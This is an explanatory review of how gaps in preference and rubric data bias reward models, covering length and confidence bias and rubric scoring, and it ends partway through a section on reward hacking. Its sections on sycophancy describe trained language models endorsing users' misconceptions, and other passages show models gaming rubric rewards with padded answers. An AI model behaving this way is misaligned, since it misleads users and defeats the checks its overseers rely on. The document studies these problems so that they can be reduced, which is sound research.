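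Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that works without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities and trains directly on the comparisons, so gaps in the comparisons affect it too.

### Every comparison has a loser

Preference data arguably does include negatives, since every comparison contains a response that somebody rejected. The rejected response is also better matched to the preferred one than a photograph of a kitchen is to a photograph of surfing, because both responses answer the same prompt and often come from the same model.

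The annotator's choice applies to the whole response. Suppose a long, accurate, polite answer beats a short, wrong, curt one. The record doesn't show whether the second answer lost because it was short, wrong or curt, so each of these attributes remains unlabeled. If annotators have to choose, ties also go unrecorded. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when annotators disagree about a pair, they may have lasting differences in taste, or they may have had no preference and picked one anyway.

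Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses and always choose the more accurate one. In 90 of the pairs, the more accurate response is also the longer one.

| What the reward depends on | Right when the accurate response is longer | Right when the accurate response is shorter | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Length | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |

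The length reward would also score about 90% on a test set drawn from the same source. Only the other 10 pairs distinguish the two rewards.

The effect on the language model could be severe. If the reward model's scores depend only on which response is longer, the Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices best when the longer response scores about 2.2 points more (the natural logarithm of 90/10). Suppose that, before training, the language model was equally likely to give a short correct answer or a long wrong one to some question. After training with β = 0.5, it would give the long wrong answer about 99% of the time.

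Because accuracy fits all 100 labels, the reward model would learn to reward accuracy if it could always tell which response is more accurate. But judging accuracy takes knowledge, which makes it harder than measuring length. Suppose the reward model can identify the more accurate response in only 80% of pairs, regardless of which response is longer. The table shows how many points the best-fitting reward then gives a response for being longer than the other and for seeming more accurate.

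| Pairs in which the accurate response is shorter | Points for being longer | Points for seeming more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 of 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In the first row, length always outweighs apparent accuracy, so the reward model gets all 10 informative pairs wrong. Once there are more than 20 informative pairs, apparent accuracy outweighs length. The annotators made no mistakes in any of these cases. Researchers have measured biases toward length and flattery in real reward models, though other causes can contribute.

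### When two good qualities usually appear together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested the effect of such correlations with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. They used two of them, truthfulness and how well a response follows instructions. To create labels with a known cause, they always preferred the response with the higher value of

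¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities from set to set. They trained the reward models on the texts and the choices but not the scores. The table shows the models' accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

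| Correlation in training | Pairs like the training data | Pairs where the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. The conflicting pairs were harder even without any correlation, presumably because the two qualities partly offset each other and leave the responses closer in overall value.

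In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in which two qualities conflict is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This share is about 28% at a correlation of 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. The 10% share in the accuracy-and-length example corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. So real preference data probably contains many informative pairs for these two qualities, but it could contain almost none for qualities that conflict less often.

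Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this requirement latent positivity. Every combination of the attributes that affect people's choices must have some chance of appearing in the data. A perfect correlation between attributes violates the condition, as in the surfboard collection, where one combination was missing. A strong correlation only makes the effects harder to estimate. For example, annotators rarely see an answer that is both complete and short. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since data from several settings can sometimes make up for a missing combination.

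A team can also choose which pairs to label. Generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge it, so Han and colleagues propose generating a large pool of responses and paying only for the most informative comparisons. Their method favors pairs that help determine the parts of the model that most affect its final behavior. For the same number of labels, it gave better results than common ways of choosing pairs, on synthetic data and in DPO experiments with film reviews and chatbot conversations. But it can only select responses that are already in the pool.

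### Four responses with the same values

Sometimes the pool lacks a kind of response entirely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, secularity adds the same amount to every score and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. No number of choices between these candidates can then show who would have preferred a religious answer. For this reason, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the preferences that a dataset can measure and those that its annotators express.

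To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the responses of 21 language models. They used two dimensions that explain much of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties and respect for authority. Secular-rational values emphasize reason and individual autonomy.
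- Survival values emphasize economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasize such things as diversity, environmental protection and participation in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses were hand-picked, with one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Preferences varied widely within every country but were distributed similarly across countries.

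The 21 models then answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o compared the values in each answer with those in the balanced response. On the hand-labeled responses, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time. In English, almost all of the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which covers only 41% of the human scores.

Preference datasets usually offer people at most four responses. When researchers sampled four responses from a model, 60% to 80% of the sets had no response expressing traditional values or none expressing survival values. Averaged over the models, 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival response, which implies that the share without a traditional response was even higher, at 85%. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, since four differently worded answers can express the same values.

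The researchers addressed this by having one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. The models could write such responses but seldom did so by default.

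### What models learn from varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the wider choice improved training by comparing three sets of candidate responses to about 5,500 prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one set by independent sampling and another by negatively correlated sampling. The third set was PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. GPT-4o then chose the response in each group that best expressed a given value.

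The researchers used these choices to adapt models in four ways:

- Prompting: the model sees ten earlier prompts with the chosen responses.
- Fine-tuning: the model learns to reproduce the chosen responses.
- DPO: after fine-tuning, the model also learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses.
- GRPO: after fine-tuning, the model writes new responses, and GPT-4o rewards those that express the value better than a response in the dataset.

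The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the adapted Llama 3.3 70B above the original model at expressing the value. A result of 50% means no change.

| Value and method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, prompting | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional, DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
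| Traditional, GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival, prompting | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival, fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival, DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

Varied responses from one model were more useful than ordinary responses from 21 models. The varied responses also helped models learn values they already tended to express. For secular-rational values, DPO's result with a smaller Llama model rose from about 53% to 70%. A common value can be as hard to learn as a rare one if all the candidate responses express it equally. Prompting was the weakest method. With the smaller model and the varied responses, it scored 43% for survival values, which was lower than its score with PRISM's original responses.

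GPT-4o both chose the responses and graded the results, so this experiment measures how well a model can learn GPT-4o's choices, not how well the adapted models would please people. The design is reasonable for the researchers' question, because the models learned little from the same grader when the candidates were alike.

### What the value dimensions leave out

A set of candidate responses that doesn't cover the two dimensions lacks variety, but a set could cover all four values and still leave out, say, a blunt answer or one that admits uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues chose the dimensions because they are broad differences that a good preference dataset should at least be able to capture. They acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker because they measured its benefits only on these dimensions.

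Participants may also have chosen responses for reasons unrelated to values, such as tone. The main analysis excludes all cases where participants chose the default Llama response, which they did 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. That response usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. Including those choices shifts preferences toward self-expression, although many people in every country still lean the other way. The 41% figure therefore probably overstates how poorly the models match what people choose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

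Asking a model for diverse responses doesn't separate their attributes. If the model writes its traditional answers in a formal tone and its secular ones in a casual tone, annotators' choices will entangle values with tone. The researchers did not test for this.

### When different people ask different questions

The missing combinations in the cases so far concerned the responses, but a dataset can also lack combinations of annotators and prompts. In one part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the prompts are requests for help and the labels show which response is more helpful. In the other part, the prompts are attempts to provoke harmful answers and the labels show which response is less harmful. The original labels don't show which response to an ordinary request is less harmful, or which response to a harmful request is more helpful.

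Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of this dataset to which other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations. They defined ρ here as the share of training examples in which the annotator's goal matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, the goal always matches, as in the original dataset. At ρ = 0.5, the two are unrelated. They built six training sets of 30,000 examples each and trained three reward models, all of which knew the annotator's goal:

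- The base model takes the goal as one more input alongside the text.
- The two-headed model converts the text into a shared set of features, then scores those features with a separate component for each goal.
- The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the goal from the shared features. Training penalizes features that make this prediction easy, so that the reward depends less on the type of prompt.

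The table shows their accuracy on test examples where the goal and the prompt did not match. The last column gives the adversarial model's accuracy on matching examples for comparison.

| ρ | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial | Adversarial, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
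| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With no mismatched examples in training, all three models did little better than guessing on them, and the adversarial model did worst. When a tenth of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model did best and had already achieved more than half of its eventual gain. A better design can therefore help a model learn more from a few contrasting examples but can't replace them, as Singh and colleagues also found with skis and skateboards. Accuracy on matching examples, however, was highest when training included few or no mismatches.

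The condition that fails at ρ = 1 is called overlap. It requires that for each annotator goal, every combination of prompt features and response features has some chance of appearing. Writing c for the goal and z for a combination of features, the condition is

0 < P(z | c) < 1.

The models in this experiment had an advantage that few real projects could provide, because developers seldom know what an annotator was trying to judge. A team can make overlap more likely by assigning prompts to annotators at random, and learn about annotators' goals by asking them to explain their choices. Zhang and colleagues did some of this for Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, collected with negatively correlated sampling. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, and 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation. But annotators wrote many of the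 prompts themselves, so their topics can still be related to their preferences.

### What pairs can't show about people

When annotators have different tastes, a response's score also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that with enough data, DPO ranks responses by how often a random annotator would prefer them to a random alternative from the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, two equal-sized groups of annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. Increasing a third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. A dataset that leaves out some kinds of response can therefore distort the scores of those it includes.

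Pairwise choices also hide which preferences tend to occur in the same person. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use a classic example about buses. Suppose people choose between a blue bus, a red bus from company A and a red bus from company B, and every pair splits them evenly. At least two explanations fit, and they predict different choices when all three buses are available:

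| Explanation | Blue | Red, company A | Red, company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking one bus is unrelated to liking another | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| People care mainly about color | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The researchers prove this more generally for a model in which people's utilities, meaning how much they value each option, follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more options, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations predict exactly the same pairwise choices. For example, if all options have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are. But choices of the best option out of three determine the averages and correlations, apart from an overall shift and scale that never affect a choice.

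The practical benefit varied. In one test with synthetic data, models predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, best-of-three choices raised the same kind of model's accuracy by up to about five percentage points, but it stayed within about two points of a simpler model that ignores correlations. None of these tests used chatbot responses.

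This problem differs from entangled attributes because it concerns correlations across people, such as whether those who like one response also like another. Accuracy and length are correlated across responses. If the most accurate response is usually also the longest, having annotators choose the best of three responses instead of two still won't show which quality mattered. To separate the two qualities, an annotator needs to compare a short accurate response with a long inaccurate one, which takes only one pair.

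## Finding and removing entangled attributes in a reward model

Testers can also use pairs of responses to check a trained reward model. To find out whether it rewards length, they make a response longer, change as little else as possible, and compare the two scores. Two responses that differ in only one attribute are called a counterfactual pair. Comparing ordinary long answers with ordinary short ones would not show whether the model rewards length itself, because long answers often contain more information.

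### Rewriting a response twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test for five attributes: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means excessive agreement with the user. For each attribute, they used 100 questions and followed these steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add the attribute, such as jargon.
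3. It rewrites the new version to take the attribute out again.
4. The reward model scores the versions from steps 2 and 3.
5. Three people each say which of these two versions they prefer, and the majority decides.

The third step is needed because rewriting has side effects. GPT-4o may fix a clumsy sentence while adding jargon, and comparing that rewrite with the original answer would count the effect of the fix as an effect of the jargon. Both versions in the final pair are rewrites, so these side effects should mostly cancel out.

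They don't cancel out completely. In one of the paper's examples for length, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", which is longer but also more technical and specific.

The test measures skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the attribute higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from that of most people. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if most people prefer the version with jargon in 20 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it in 20 different pairs, both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree on 40 pairs, so the model's miscalibration is 40%.

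### What the test found

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference comparisons. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for structure, where the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

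The human choices are an unreliable standard for two of the attributes, length and sycophancy. The researchers measured agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people flipping coins would average 75% on this scale, or slightly less if some declared a tie. The judges averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, about what chance would predict, so no reward model could match their majority vote closely. Agreement was better for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), although the judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves.

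To find the source of the bias, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This fits the idea that the models exaggerated small imbalances in their training data, but it doesn't show how much of the bias came from that data. The reward models started out as language models, which may already have been biased, and the researchers didn't retrain them on data with a different imbalance.

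### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training comparisons in which neither response had the attribute. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response and kept the original preference. This fills the equivalent of a mismatched cell in the surfboard table with pairs in which a good plain answer beats a worse one full of jargon. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each attribute and trained the reward models further on them. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

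| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stayed about the same. The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon, but the intervals for the other three attributes include zero.

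The new pairs always put the attribute in the losing response, which trains the model to penalize it rather than ignore it. This helps when a model favors jargon far more than people do. But the reward models already chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and structured ones about equally often, so lowering both rates moved the models further from people's choices.

### Do annotators reward sycophancy?

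Researchers usually define sycophancy more narrowly than this test does, as agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) traced it partly to preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model that predicted the annotators' choices from these features. A single feature changed the chance that annotators preferred a response by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

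"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison entangles agreement with detail, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive response still scored higher 45% of the time.

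Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but using it to pick the highest-scoring of several responses reduced others. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

### How training can amplify a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference for agreement in the data makes a language model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it in 30% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that response a reward about 0.2 higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.5, the model ends up agreeing 39% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 76% of the time.

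This lead can come only from mixed pairs, in which one response agrees and the other corrects, because an attribute that both responses share cancels out. The lead is an average of log-odds, so it also depends on how strongly annotators prefer one response. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the time in nine kinds of mixed pair but only 5% of the time in a tenth. The average is then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 ≈ −0.11, so correction gets the higher reward on average, even though annotators lean toward agreement in nine of the ten kinds of pair. The average can also be misleading under strong optimization, because a few sycophantic responses with very high scores may dominate the result.

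To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a false belief or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger number of candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The researchers also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase, but they did not test it.

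### When agreeing is the right answer

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators favor flattery in general. They sorted users' claims by validity, because agreeing with a user who is right is a good answer. A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched human judgments about inappropriate agreement in about 92% of test cases.

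The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was preferred than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote on answers to their own prompts.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
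| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often concentrated where validation is appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment well, but is less true of Chatbot Arena, whose largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm.

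Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as in Chatbot Arena. This might explain the exception, but annotators for Community Alignment also wrote many of their own prompts, and the datasets differ in other ways.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Sharma and colleagues tested whether matching the user's beliefs helps a response win when truthfulness and other features are held constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the more agreeable response wins and whether the agreement was warranted. Amplification can be strong even when the average gap is small. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed, more than the 55% in the example above.

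Whether a reward model can distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement is still disputed. If most claims in the data are valid, agreeing with the user nearly always coincides with being right, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this risk themselves. Comparisons in which correcting a false claim beats endorsing it would prevent this.

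Neither side has tested this directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on the preference data, and Shapira and colleagues did not examine the data behind the public reward models. Researchers could train two reward models on equal amounts of data, one with many such corrections and one with none, and compare the resulting language models. Even that comparison would not account for other causes of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any retraining.

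### Repairs that need no list of biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to name each attribute before they could correct for it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A language model lists these qualities for each question, then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse. The better version is marked as preferred in the new comparison.

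A second kind of pair teaches the reward model what to ignore. Each one puts two existing answers under an unrelated question and is labeled a tie. Because neither answer addresses the question, the reward model has to learn not to reward differences in length or tone. In one setup, the method reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. Training with the rewritten pairs alone gave worse results, so the tied pairs contributed to the gain.

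*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model rather than the data. It splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. A second network is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever information makes the prediction possible. Information that predicts the annotators' choices should therefore end up in the first part.

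To test this, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They call this a test of sycophancy, but the phrase has nothing to do with agreeing with a user's mistake. On test pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses, training with the added phrase instead of clean data lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for theirs.

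In many training pairs, the phrase could not explain which response was preferred. If the phrase was added to each response independently, both responses or neither had it in 32% of pairs, and only the rejected one had it in another 4%. Without such pairs, the method would have had no way to keep the phrase out of the first part.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, asked when such a separation is possible. They assume that hidden factors, called latent variables, determine each response, and that some are biases and others are genuine qualities. When the bias can be measured, for example by counting words, the method keeps only factors that are statistically independent of it. They prove that a model can recover these factors under certain conditions. However, the method may discard a genuine quality such as thoroughness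 if it tends to make answers longer.

Without such a measurement, the method relies on differences between annotators. If one annotator likes long answers and another likes lists, but both care about accuracy, they share accuracy. The proof requires that every annotator cares about all the genuine qualities and that no bias is common to all annotators. If every annotator likes long answers, the data can't show that length is a bias.

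### When a repair moves the bias elsewhere

Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, against a public reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
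|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and was right less often. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that checked only those would have missed the problem. Sycophancy did not clearly change. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, which shows that the penalty caused the decline.

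Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, because hedges take up words, and that reward models tend to score the resulting confident answers highly. This is plausible, but the experiment used one small language model and one reward model. Confidence rose as accuracy fell, but the experiment does not show that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy.

An invented example shows how a bias can grow although nobody has touched it. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one for each standard deviation of extra confidence. A repair removes the points for length. If both attributes are normally distributed and β = 1, the average confidence of the trained model's responses rises by these amounts, in standard deviations:

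| Correlation between length and confidence before training | Rise without the repair | Rise with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, longer responses are less confident, so the reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence, and removing that reward doubles the rise. In the last row, the same repair reduces both biases. All three rows use the same reward model and differ only in how the language model behaved before training.

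For this reason, a team cannot tell which outcome it will get from any score calculated on a fixed set of test responses, even if the true quality of every response is known. Lamparth and colleagues prove this and construct four cases with identical test results. In the first, the repair works. In the second, it improves quality but shifts another bias. In the third, it replaces one bias with another without improving quality. In the fourth, it overcorrects and lowers quality.

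A correction for length bias can reduce the overall correlation between reward and length while creating a bias toward shorter answers. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models, the average size of that correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to one set of prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original.

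Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. Another 12 showed that the trained model had improved but did not report the effect on a full set of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained model's true quality. The repairs may have worked, but the published evidence can't rule out that they failed.

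### Adding contrast cases for one attribute

The same problem can affect a team that adds comparisons in which a short accurate answer beats a long inaccurate one. If the short answers also sound more confident, the new pairs reward confidence along with accuracy. The team can prevent this by making some of the short accurate answers hesitant and some of the long inaccurate ones confident. It should also keep comparisons in which a long accurate answer wins, so that the reward model doesn't learn that short answers are better. The team can label pairs that differ only in length as ties.

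Before adding training pairs, the team should run the counterfactual test on several attributes and compare the results with people's choices. If the reward model already likes an attribute less than people do, adding pairs that penalize it will widen the gap, as may have happened with sycophancy in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. They tested the repaired reward model on fixed pairs and on RewardBench, so their results don't show how a language model trained with it would behave, even for jargon and vagueness, where the gains were clear.

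To check the effects of a repair, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the reward model from before and after it, either to train a language model briefly or to pick the best of several responses. The team then compares the two sets of responses for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. It should repeat the test with a second language model of a different origin, because the result can depend on how the attributes are correlated in the language model before training. A bias that the team doesn't measure can still grow unnoticed.

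## Writing rubrics that say what to avoid

A preference comparison doesn't show why one response won. A team can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing a rubric in advance, which is a list of weighted criteria for what a good response to one prompt should do. During training, a language model checks each response against the rubric, and software turns its judgments into a reward. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

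Rubrics can include presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease, and absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something, such as a false claim. A response that meets an absence criterion is a verified negative, because the judge has looked for the fault and found none. If no criterion mentions a fault, nobody checks for it, and the response loses no points for it.

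### Nine things to include and one to avoid

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|.

The weight wₖ is positive if criterion k describes something desirable and negative if it describes a fault. The verdict gₖ is 1 if the judge finds what criterion k describes in the response and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them.

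Suppose a rubric has nine presence criteria and one absence criterion, each worth one point:

| | Presence criteria met | Fault avoided | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 6 of 9 | Yes | (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7 |
| Padded answer | 9 of 9 | No | (9 + 0)/10 = 0.9 |

Training on this reward favors the padded answer. The absence criterion would have to be worth more than three points to reverse the order.

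HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations and criteria written by physicians, uses a slightly different formula. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, divided by the total of the positive points. The careful answer would get 6/9 ≈ 0.67 and the padded one (9 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.89, so the padded answer would still rank higher.

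A negative weight doesn't always mark an absence criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes a HealthBench rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The rubric deducts 5 points for not advising the user to seek professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. A model avoids this penalty by adding the advice, so the item works as a presence criterion. Finding out how much of a rubric covers faults therefore requires reading what the judge has to check for each item.

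### Why faults are harder to list

People who write rubrics usually start from a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer. They also asked for "pitfall" criteria, such as avoiding misinformation. But a reference answer shows which facts belong in a response and gives little indication of the mistakes other responses will make.

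Mahmoud and colleagues add that a writer can list the facts, disclaimers and headings a response should include, but there are far too many ways for it to be misleading, bloated or subtly false to list them all. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that also discusses the solubility of calcium carbonate in acid still gets full marks, although the user has no use for that fact, because few people would think to forbid it beforehand.

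### What training did to each kind of criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

The table shows how well responses satisfied each kind of RubricHub criterion before and after training.

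| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
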